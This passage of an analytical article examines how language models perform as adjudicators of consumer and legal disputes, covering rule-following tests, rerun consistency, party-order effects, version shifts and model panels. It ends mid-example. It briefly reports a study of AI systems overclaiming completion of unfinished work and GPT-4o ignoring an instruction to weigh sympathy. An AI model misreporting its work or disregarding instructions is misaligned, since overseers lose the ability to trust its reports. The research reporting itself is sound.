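No rule clearly covers the SIM restriction, since it isn't wear and the phone isn't broken. The seller may have concealed it deliberately, which would justify a refund, but nothing in the file shows that the seller knew. A careful adjudicator would notice the gap and ask whether the seller knew, or pass the case to someone with the authority to decide cases the rules don't cover, rather than apply the nearest rule and justify it confidently.

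### The rules in the CyberJurors prompt

Sun and colleagues' prompt for final verdicts contains eight judgment rules. The right-hand column shows which side each rule tends to help.

| Judgment rule, shortened | Tends to help |
|---|---|
| A refund requires a serious mismatch, a serious quality problem or deliberate concealment, with conclusive evidence | Seller |
| No refund if the goods match the description and the seller hid nothing, barring special circumstances | Seller |
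| A description or inspection report in the chat outweighs the display photographs | Either |
| Wear is normal in used goods, and "almost brand new" isn't a false description, unless there is a major fault or obvious wear that the seller didn't mention | Seller |
| If the seller showed the goods in the listing and the chat, the buyer knew what they were buying | Seller |
| A buyer who didn't read the listing and chat carefully should lose "unless necessary" | Seller |
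| Check whether either side fabricated evidence or was careless | Either |
| Judge the goods by their condition at shipping and on arrival, and look for signs that the buyer has used them | Seller |

Six of the eight rules mainly give reasons to refuse a refund, and none makes a refund the default. Some leave a lot to the adjudicator's judgment, since "special circumstances" and "unless necessary" could cover almost anything. Read literally, the rule about careless buyers means that a buyer can lose for not reading the description carefully, even if it contained almost no detail.

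### Did the rules teach the model anything?

Adding these rules to the simplest prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the 4.6-point gain mentioned earlier, which is about 45 of the 986 tuning cases. Sun and colleagues tested their later additions for statistical significance, but not this one.

Sellers won 619 of the 986 cases, and the model leaned towards buyers. Any text that made it more sceptical of buyers would probably have raised its score, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned how this marketplace works and applied the rules to the evidence.

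The published scores make it possible to work out how much of the lean remained. They include the F1 score, which for each side is

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + all errors)

With the rules, the model made 407 errors. Its F1 score averaged 0.5875 across the two sides, or 0.5887 when weighted by each side's number of cases. These averages imply an F1 of 0.583 for buyers and 0.592 for sellers. Based on those scores, the model matched about 284 of the 367 buyer wins and 295 of the 619 seller wins, a total that fits the reported accuracy.

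Even with six rules against refunds, the model kept most of its lean toward buyers. It agreed with the juries in 77 percent of the cases that buyers won, but in only 48 percent of those that sellers won. It found for the buyer in about 62 percent of cases, while the juries did so in 37 percent.

The same calculation doesn't work for the model without rules, because its published scores on the tuning cases are inconsistent. On the separate test cases, it matched 82 percent of buyer wins and 36 percent of seller wins. If it performed similarly on the tuning cases, adding the rules made it match slightly fewer buyer wins and many more seller wins. That suggests part of the improvement came from a weaker lean toward buyers. This is an inference from totals, since nobody has published which verdicts changed or why.

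Reversing a rule would be a much better test of whether models follow the rules. A tester could take cases in which the chat and the photographs disagree, tell the model that the photographs count for more, and see whether its verdicts reverse in those cases and stay the same in others. If the rules act only as a hint that buyers usually lose, reversing this one should change very little. A simpler check would replace all eight rules with one sentence saying that sellers win about 63 percent of cases. If accuracy still rose by 4.6 points, it would be hard to attribute the original gain to the content of the rules.

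### Changing the law while the accident stays the same

Nobody seems to have run the reversal test on consumer disputes, but Posner and Saran (2026) ran a similar test on a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*. They gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger with $750,000 in pain-and-suffering damages sues the friend who was driving. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

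Which state's law applies depends on where the court is. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. Since the accident always happens in one state and both parties live in the other, moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota reverses the correct answer. The experimenters also swapped the two states and varied which party was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. Together, these changes produced eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

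GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 percent. The judges followed the law 52 percent of the time.

GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, so it scored 50 percent, the same score expected from guessing. Its choice was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A test with only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score, so testers need to reverse rules as well as count correct answers.

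The perfect scores come from a narrow test. All 200 runs concern one accident, and a previous judge had already settled the facts in written findings. Each side's legal memorandum also cited the relevant law. The model therefore didn't have to search a rulebook or decide whom to believe, which is much of the work in the phone dispute.

The comparison also makes the judges look worse than they probably were. They had only 50 minutes, and South Dakota's test is loose enough that Posner and Saran doubt whether a judge who chose the state of the accident was wrong. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the experimenters read the law as requiring it in 46 percent.

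Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party in this case, but the judges in an earlier experiment did. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had already decided. Across the four versions of the appeal, an earlier ruling either supported or undermined the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. When the ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the students upheld it 91 percent of the time and the judges only 40 percent. The judges' figure is based on very few people, because the 31 judges were spread over four versions.

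Some newer models were less resistant to sympathy. Sympathy affected the outcome in four of the eight tests where a model read the full documents instead of summaries. In one of those four, it moved the model in the opposite direction from the judges.

Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and instructed it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o still dismissed the defendant's remorse as irrelevant. This was a failure to follow the instruction, even if it may sound principled in a war crimes trial. If a marketplace wrote a hardship exception into its rules, a model could similarly apply the ordinary rule instead, because that is how adjudication usually looks in its training data.

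### Official rules and public facts

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events. Each bet has written rules on what counts as a "yes". When users dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those who commit more tokens get more votes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web search to decide 259 disputed bets under the official rulebook. They ran each model three times and took its majority answer.

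| Model | Agreed with the token vote | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures are far above the best single model's 63.5 percent on VerdictBench. They are hard to interpret, though, because Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 bets ended in "no", so there is no base rate to compare them with.

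The models may also have found some answers online. The researchers told them in the prompt to use only information from before the vote, but the paper describes no technical barrier to reading later pages. One disputed bet was on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. It drew over $200 million in trading and the press covered the result, so a model searching for the facts could easily have come across the outcome. Even a model that kept to the date limit might have found the betting odds, which can reflect how traders expected the vote to go.

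The version of GPT-4o built for search ranked last, so leaks can't have given every model the answer every time. Testing with a search tool limited to pages archived before each vote would show how much leaks affected the results.

The suit bet resembles a dispute over whether a scratched phone is "almost new", since both involve deciding whether a description fits. Zelenskyy appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, everyone could see the photographs, and the argument was over whether this counted as a suit. In a dispute over a phone, people often disagree about the scratch as well. Most facts behind a Polymarket bet are public and reported by many independent sources, while the facts about a parcel come from two people who both want the money. The reference verdict is also odd, since the people voting may have money on the outcome.

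The study also tested whether models can spot trouble in a rule before it causes a dispute. Four models read the rules of 1,098 bets, and predicted which ones users had later disputed. Half had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the best model was right 57 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from messy events and conflicting reports, which nobody can see in the wording of the rule.

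### Long rulebooks

Companies also use models as customer-service agents, which talk to customers and take actions such as cancelling an order or issuing a refund. An agent can understand a rule and still fail a test by entering the wrong order number, so tests of these agents probably understate how well models understand rules. The tests are still relevant to a marketplace that wants a model to carry out its own verdicts.

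*Mix-Ecom* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 82 rules drawn from real customer service in Chinese online shopping. The rules have many branches. For example, a customer who complains about quality has to send pictures. If the pictures support the complaint, the agent first offers a small payment, and arranges a return only if that doesn't settle the matter. If the pictures don't support the complaint, the customer may still be able to return the goods, but the agent treats the return as a change of mind, and the customer may have to pay the postage. Customers can get their money back and keep the goods only if the products are fresh or perishable.

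The best system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 62.2 percent of all tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on complaints and returns, completing 58.2 percent. About 63 percent of GPT-4o's failures came from disregarding detailed rules. In one failure, a customer wanted to change the address on a parcel in transit. This requires three changes to the shop's records, but the model made only two.

The models did use the rules. When Zhou and colleagues took the rules away, GPT-4o's score fell from 46.7 to 2.2 percent on delivery tasks and from 32.9 to 17.6 percent on complaints and returns. The drop may have been smaller for complaints and returns because a model can partly guess how a shop handles a faulty product, but can't guess which records to update for a delivery.

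Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right rule. The researchers added a step that cut the rulebook down to the rules relevant to the conversation, and removed faulty reasoning from the model's notes. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 53.5 to 60.5 percent and GPT-4o's from 43.1 to 49.2 percent. A marketplace could similarly sort disputes by type and show the model only the rules for that type, but if a complaint were mislabeled, the model might not see the rule that should decide it.

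An agent that follows a rule once may not do so again. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 53 support tasks for home appliances and furniture. GPT-4o succeeded in 44 percent of single attempts, but it completed only 17 percent of tasks in all of three attempts and 8 percent in all of eight. The customer's manner also affected the results. On 20 selected tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 58 percent of the time with calm, patient customers who expressed themselves clearly, and 40 percent with angry, impatient and vague ones. Anger alone lowered the score by only about three points. Impatience and vagueness lowered it more, probably because the agent never got the information it needed.

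Later models do better on this kind of work. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a test of agents handling airline bookings under a written policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 72 percent of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, and GPT-5.4 about 46 percent. Agents mishandled both requests they should have refused and requests they should have carried out. These scores date from the first half of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

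*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates two kinds of failure that a single score combines. An agent can do something the policy forbids, such as granting a change to a customer who isn't eligible, or it can skip a required step, such as checking the customer's identity. An adjudicator could make the second kind of mistake by ruling before the seller has had a chance to reply. If the verdict was still correct, a comparison with old verdicts would count it as a success. The paper's remedy is to turn the policy into a flowchart and have a separate checker compare the agent's progress with it at each turn of the conversation.

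### Rules with more than one reading

Most of these tests assume that each case has a right answer under the rules, but for *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote cases without one. They searched Amazon's return policy for ambiguous wording, such as the requirement that an item be in "unused condition", and wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on how that wording is read. For example, it is arguable whether someone who has tried on a pair of shoes indoors has used them. The agent's options included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal.

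Four models, including GPT-5, handled each request with ten different simulated customers. The models often disagreed on identical cases. Each one agreed with itself more than with the others, so the disagreement wasn't just random, and each model seems to have its own usual way of interpreting the policy. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially, which suggests that the policy is at least partly at fault.

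A marketplace that chooses a model is therefore also choosing how its rules will be interpreted, possibly without realising it. Replacing the model could change who wins a dispute, even if the rules stay the same.

Extraverted and neurotic customers also got better outcomes than agreeable ones, and the agent's assigned personality affected how often it refused. In the car accident case, by contrast, sympathy had no effect on any of the eight models, perhaps because a clear rule leaves less room for irrelevant details to matter than a vague one does. But the simulated customers could argue back, unlike the people in the accident case, so the differences between customers may come from persistence rather than personality. The model that Borkakoty and colleagues used for grading also matched human labels for the type of outcome only 56 percent of the time, so the finer comparisons are uncertain.

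### Is strictness a good thing?

There is a strong case for strict rules in disputes over small sums. Two buyers with the same scratched phone should get the same answer, even if one writes a more moving message. Sellers can read the rules and work out what they have to disclose. Strictness also makes decisions easier to challenge, because a losing party can't appeal against a reason that nobody has disclosed. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy swayed the judges, but none mentioned it in their written reasons.

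The case against following rules strictly is that whoever writes them can't foresee everything. Lawyers call strict rule-following "formalism", and its critics, the legal realists, hold that judges do and sometimes should depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. Posner and Saran lean towards the realist view. They point out that GPT-4o decided much like the law students, and that few people would prefer students to experienced judges. The damages cap is also awkward for formalists. Some judges in the experiment avoided applying it, and in 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down because it violated the right to a jury trial.

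The comparison with students is less convincing for marketplaces. An eBay arbitrator works through a decision tree and has no general authority to improve the law, so an adjudicator who reliably applied the tree would be doing the job well. Marketplaces also write their own rules and can change them much faster than a legislature. The realists' point about unforeseen cases still applies, though, and the used phone is such a case. A strict model might refuse a refund for the SIM restriction because none of the eight rules mentions it, and would then refuse every later buyer with the same problem. Human adjudicators would probably disagree, which is unfair to some buyers but brings the gap in the rules to somebody's attention. If the model always refuses and gives a sensible-sounding reason, the marketplace may only learn of the gap from buyers who appeal.

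## Does the same dispute get the same verdict every time?

When a recent model decides the same case twice from the same file, it usually reaches the same verdict, and the flips are mainly in close cases. Swapping the order of the two parties can change more verdicts than rerunning the case. Switching to a new model or version can be worse, because it can move many verdicts in the same direction. In one study of 99 customer disputes, Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14, and Opus 4.8 ruled against the customer in ten of those 14.

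A marketplace can easily miss inconsistent verdicts because it normally decides each case only once. Two buyers with identical complaints may get different verdicts without either finding out.

### Running the same case again

A language model chooses each word from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most likely word, so every run should be identical. In practice runs still differ, probably because providers' servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences change which word is chosen. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named a different winner for the identical question at temperature 0. The test used 500 hard legal questions taken from real cases between two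 parties.

The main evidence for consumer disputes is a repeat test on VerdictBench. Sun and colleagues ran every system five times on the same 100 randomly chosen cases, at a temperature of 0.7. They used Cochran's Q test to check whether some runs scored higher than others. The p-values, or the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least that large, ranged from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.91 for CyberJurors. None fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers concluded that all the systems were stable.

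That conclusion doesn't follow, because the test compares total scores and not individual verdicts. The formula is

Q = (k − 1) × (k ΣG² − (ΣG)²) / ΣL(k − L)

where k is the number of runs, G is the number of correct verdicts in a run, and L is the number of runs in which a given case came out right. The top grows when the runs have different totals. The bottom grows when individual cases flip, since a case that is always right or always wrong adds nothing to it. For the same spread of totals, then, more flipping makes Q smaller and the system look more stable.

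Suppose an adjudicator decides all 100 cases by tossing a coin, and gets 46, 55, 50, 44 and 55 of them right in five runs. The top of the formula is 2,040 and the bottom is about 500, so Q is about 4.1 and the p-value is about 0.40. The coin passes comfortably, as it would in 95 percent of such tests, although about 94 of the 100 cases received both verdicts at some point. An adjudicator that gave different verdicts on only five cases, getting all five wrong in the first run and right in the other four, would fail badly, with a p-value of 0.0005.

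For the same reason, the higher p-value for CyberJurors is not evidence that a simulated jury is more stable than a single model. Sun and colleagues could check this with their existing runs by counting the cases that got the same verdict all five times.

Studies of other judging tasks give some idea of how consistent a model's verdicts on consumer disputes might be. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better of two written answers. Each model judged each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the runs departed from the model's own majority verdict on that pair. Each model was unanimous on eight to ten of the pairs, but on another eight, more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average to 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other.

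These figures are probably higher than rerunning alone would produce. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips are order effects.

Newer and larger models can be much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether other AI systems had been honest about work they hadn't finished. It judged 774 items eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1 percent of them. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements were over whether a system had failed to mention a gap or had claimed that there wasn't one. Small models can also be consistent. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models were run five times each at temperature 0.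 Agreement between runs was never below 95.5 percent, and a small model, Gemma 2 9B, was more consistent than GPT-4o.

Much of the difference between these studies may come from how close the choices were. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a system that gives a probability with each verdict. Every verdict that changed between its runs had an average probability between 40 and 60 percent. If disputes behave the same way, how often a marketplace's verdicts change between runs will depend largely on how many of its cases are close. On VerdictBench, the human juries split 9 to 8 in about one case in eleven.

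A model can also make the same mistake every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small model called Qwen-3.5-4B answered 30 questions about contracts in each of twelve runs. It answered 17 correctly in every run, but gave the same wrong answer to two others each time.

Human adjudicators vary too, perhaps more. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases and showed less random variation than people did. A marketplace that replaced decisions by a single person with decisions by a recent model might therefore have fewer random differences between verdicts.

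### Changing the order or the wording

The order in which the parties appear in the file shouldn't affect the verdict. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 hard appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had divided the real judges. AI models wrote the arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups of other models, some allowed more reasoning than others, decided who should win. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

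Reversing the order changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the set-up. Suttle and Lillis compared this with how often a model gave its usual answer when it decided the same case repeatedly without any arguments, and concluded that order mattered much more than random variation in almost every set-up. But the first figure compares two runs with each other, while the second compares each run with the model's usual answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time. If its departures were spread evenly across the cases, two runs on the same case would disagree about 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). If they all came from a few cases in which it was about equally likely to choose either side, two runs would disagree about 8 percent of the time. The right-hand column below gives this range for five of the set-ups.

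| Model | Winner changed when order reversed | Change expected from rerunning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 24% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

Order clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, but all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed verdicts could be ordinary variation between runs. This comparison is rough because the reruns left out the arguments. Running each prompt twice in the same order would have given a cleaner baseline.

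Most of the set-ups had no consistent preference for the first or the second party. GPT-5.1 chose the first party 51 percent of the time, yet one in six of its verdicts depended on the order of the parties. A tester who checks only how often the first party wins would miss this, but reversing the order reveals it. The same test works on other tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when pairs of written answers were reversed.

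The verdict also depends on how well each side argues. In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, each AI advocate was randomly assigned to either side of the cases, so each would have won about half the time if the choice of advocate had made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 91 percent of the time, depending on which model judged. Some of that advantage is legitimate, because a good argument can raise a point that the other side missed. But giving the advocates the arguments from the real case made only a small difference, which suggests that presentation matters a good deal. Buyers and sellers will differ in writing skill at least as much as these advocates did, particularly if only one of them uses AI to draft the claim.

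A verdict can also change when the losing side argues back. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the side it had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11 percent of trials when it received the argument in a fresh prompt, and in 55 percent when the prompt also contained its earlier verdict. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 17 percent to 11 percent when the prompt included the earlier verdict. A marketplace that lets the loser reply to Claude in the same conversation could therefore favor whichever side argues last. It could avoid this by sending appeals to a fresh run that includes both sides' arguments.

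Rewording the platform's instructions to the model can also change the verdict. Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. The sample is very small, and where a model was already close to evenly divided, the majority could have changed by chance.

The form of the question can also affect the verdict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, score answers from 1 to 5 and separately choose between pairs of them. The scores conflicted with the choices in 23 percent of pairs, partly because a five-point scale often gives the same score to answers of different quality. A marketplace that asks a model to rate the buyer's claim from 0 to 100 instead of naming a winner should expect that difference alone to change some verdicts.

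### Changing the model

Lemon is a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange whose customers dispute things like failed transfers, card charges and withdrawals they say they didn't authorise. It sends some of these disputes to Kleros, a company that recruits online jurors and assigns them to cases at random. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, reports the results of having language models decide 99 of these cases. Each model received the same instructions and decision rules as the human jurors.

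ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The post doesn't report how many of these cases overlap, so the two models disagreed on between 11 and 17 cases. Whatever the overlap, a split this one-sided would have a probability of less than 0.013 if both models were equally likely to side with Lemon.

The post also omits how many customers the human jurors found for, but says that Claude's total was closer to theirs than ChatGPT's was. The jurors must therefore have found for at least nine customers. Nobody independently determined who should have won.

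The authors have a stake in the subject. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George is its director of research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Their post recommends panels of models, and Kleros sells decisions by panels. Kleros also presents Lemon as a customer on its website, and Lemon is a party to all 99 disputes. These disputes aren't typical complaints. According to *Introducing Kleros 2.0 Beta*, customers can go to Kleros if they are unhappy with the answer from Lemon's support staff, so the staff have probably already resolved the easy complaints. The post gives only totals, with a link to the data, and reports no repeated runs.

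Other evidence shows that the choice of model matters. The two models in Yagubyan's study preferred the same answer in only 22 of 29 pairs (kappa 0.51), even though both came from OpenAI. On VerdictBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found for the buyer in about 71 percent of cases and Grok-4 in about 50 percent, so they must have disagreed in at least one case in five.

### Changing the version

Ast and colleagues then ran the same 99 disputes through Claude Opus 4.8, the next version of the model. It gave the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 of them. The totals in the post are enough to work out the full comparison:

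| | Opus 4.8 for the customer | Opus 4.8 for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 for the customer | 4 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 for Lemon | 1 | 84 |

Agreement of 88.9 percent sounds high, but both versions usually found for Lemon, so they would have agreed often by chance. Lemon won 85.9 percent of cases under the old version and 94.9 percent under the new one. Chance agreement is therefore

0.859 × 0.949 + 0.141 × 0.051 = 0.822

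and kappa is

(0.889 − 0.822) / (1 − 0.822) = 0.37

Put another way, at least one version found for the customer in 15 cases, and the two agreed on only four of those.

Ten of the 11 changes favoured Lemon. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of

2 × (11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 0.012

Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift. If Opus 4.8 is as steady on disputes as it was in the study of unfinished work, rerunning it on 99 cases would change at most about four verdicts, roughly half in each direction. The 0.012 figure, however, assumes that the 11 changes are independent. If one new habit of reasoning decided several similar cases, the evidence that new versions generally favour companies is weaker than it would be if the changes were independent.

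Ast and colleagues found such a habit in the reasons the models gave. Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly, requiring customers to prove their case from the documents they had submitted. It also read unclear contract terms in favour of Lemon, whereas many legal systems read unclear terms in consumer contracts against the company that wrote them.

One customer disputed a card payment of about $60 to an online payment processor. The card had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the payment to the customer. Opus 4.7 rated this a strong case of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 also rated Lemon's defence as weak, but still required the customer to prove the claim. It judged a data breach at another company more likely than a failure by Lemon.

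The two versions' findings of fact were nearly the same, but they applied different burdens of proof. The marketplace or the law should set that burden. With a rule requiring the company to produce authentication evidence or refund the payment, both versions would probably have reached the same verdict. Without such a rule, the software update changed the burden of proof.

Studies of other kinds of judging show larger shifts, with no consistent direction. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude reviewed the same 24 research papers. When told in the prompt that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. Changing the prompt moved each version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, but the gap between the versions was always at least 43 points. Telling a model how often sellers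 win may therefore do little to correct its lean toward one side.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of model versions marked essays. The severity of the marks changed in every pair, sometimes up and sometimes down, even between versions from the same provider. Agreement scores improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of MiniMax. A higher version number therefore isn't evidence that a model is better at judging disputes.

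An update can also make a model less able to tell cases apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a reviewer of research proposals and gave 93 percent of them the same score. Of the proposals that version 3.1 had placed in the top 30 percent, 59 percent dropped out of that group.

A marketplace can limit unexpected changes in verdicts by requesting a specific version of a model instead of whatever the provider currently offers under the model's name. That doesn't remove run-to-run variation, and it works only while the provider still offers that version. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their test of party order, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro. A marketplace will eventually have to switch versions too, and it should then retest on its own disputes.

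Ast and colleagues also point out that if a company knew which model tended to find in its favour, it could write that model into its terms. They suggest telling both parties which model and version decided the case, and giving them a way to object.

### Would a panel of models help?

Ast and colleagues' main remedy is a panel of several models, or even dozens, to average out the biases of any one. The idea has a basis in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows if every juror is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

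A single simulated juror in CyberJurors was right 67.3 percent of the time on the tuning cases. If 17 such jurors made independent errors, the chance that at least nine would be right is

Σ C(17, i) × 0.673ⁱ × 0.327¹⁷⁻ⁱ for i = 9 to 17 ≈ 0.93

The simulated jury reached 70.2 percent, including any benefit from discussion. Its 17 jurors therefore gained about 3 points, while 17 independent jurors would have gained 26. One model plays every juror, so when it misreads a case, most of the jurors make the same mistake.

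Yang and colleagues give a formula for this that lets the chance of a correct vote vary from case to case. It uses a correlation, ρ, to measure how strongly the jurors' errors go together, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. If jurors are 67.3 percent accurate and their majority is 70.2 percent accurate, ρ is about 0.45. Yang and colleagues' own tests, which took repeated votes from one model at a time, found a ρ between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

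Voting can also strengthen a bias the jurors share. If each juror is right only 40 percent of the time on a certain kind of case, a majority of 17 independent jurors is right 20 percent of the time. CyberJurors' poor record on the narrower buyer wins is probably an example.

Repeated votes make verdicts more consistent. In Yagubyan's study, one run matched the model's 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time, three runs about 90 percent, and 11 runs 95 percent. On the closest pairs, even 15 runs matched it only 90 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement with the model's own usual answer, so repeated votes would also make a strongly biased model give its biased answer more consistently.

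Different models should make more varied mistakes than copies of the same one, but they still share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human answers as the reference. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

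where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. A panel of models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two further sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall, even when Kohli used the correct answers to calculate the weights.

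A marketplace may not know which model is best, so a mixed panel would at least protect it from relying on a bad one alone. The panel would cancel out the models' leanings only if they leaned in different directions. Most of the single models on VerdictBench leaned towards buyers, so a panel of those would too. On the Lemon cases, ChatGPT 5.5 found for three customers and Claude Opus 4.8 for five, so putting both on a panel would do little to help customers whom the human jurors thought should win.

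The disagreements within a panel may be more useful than its majority verdict. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 90.9 percent of those, which leaves them right on about 63 percent of the rest. Similarly, when all 17 of the simulated CyberJurors voted for the seller, the real jury agreed 87.9 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent when the vote was 14 to 3. A marketplace could let a unanimous panel decide and send split votes to a person, though some of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong. Nobody has tested a panel of different models on consumer disputes, and Sun and colleagues list it as future work.

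## What do models do when claims conflict or proof is missing?

Models often pick a side when the evidence doesn't justify it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models fact-checking claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "conflicting". They still chose one side on 21 to 48 percent of those claims. Models seem to do better when a system makes them identify the check that would settle the matter and lets them request its result. In many consumer disputes, though, nobody can recover the missing fact, so the verdict depends on who had to prove it.

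### What a piece of evidence is worth

An Indian truck owner bought insurance on 19 December 2002 and reported the truck stolen on the 23rd. The insurer refused to pay, saying that the theft had happened on the 18th, in a different place, and that the owner had shown its inspector another vehicle. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) uses this dispute as an example, and it contains most of the kinds of evidence an adjudicator has to weigh.

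Each side's account is weak evidence, because people with money at stake may say the same thing whether or not it's true. The insurer also admitted that its employee hadn't inspected the truck properly. That admission counts for more because it hurt the insurer's own case. The strongest evidence came from outside the dispute, in a police report that found nothing wrong with the date and place the owner gave. A court had accepted the report, and India's national consumer commission relied on it when it upheld an order to pay the owner with 10 percent interest.

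A record that one party controls, such as a seller's packing photograph or a company's login data, is usually stronger evidence than an assertion but weaker than an independent record. It is harder to fake than a statement, but the party chooses what to record and what to hand over. Two records corroborate each other only if they have separate origins. If a buyer provides a photograph of an empty box, more photographs from the same buyer add little, but a courier's record of an unusually light parcel could add a lot.

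### A case that depends on the burden of proof

Suppose someone sells a used game console with a controller for $150. The buyer says there was no controller in the box and sends a photograph of the contents. The seller has a photograph, taken before shipping, that shows the controller in the open box. Did the seller pack the controller?

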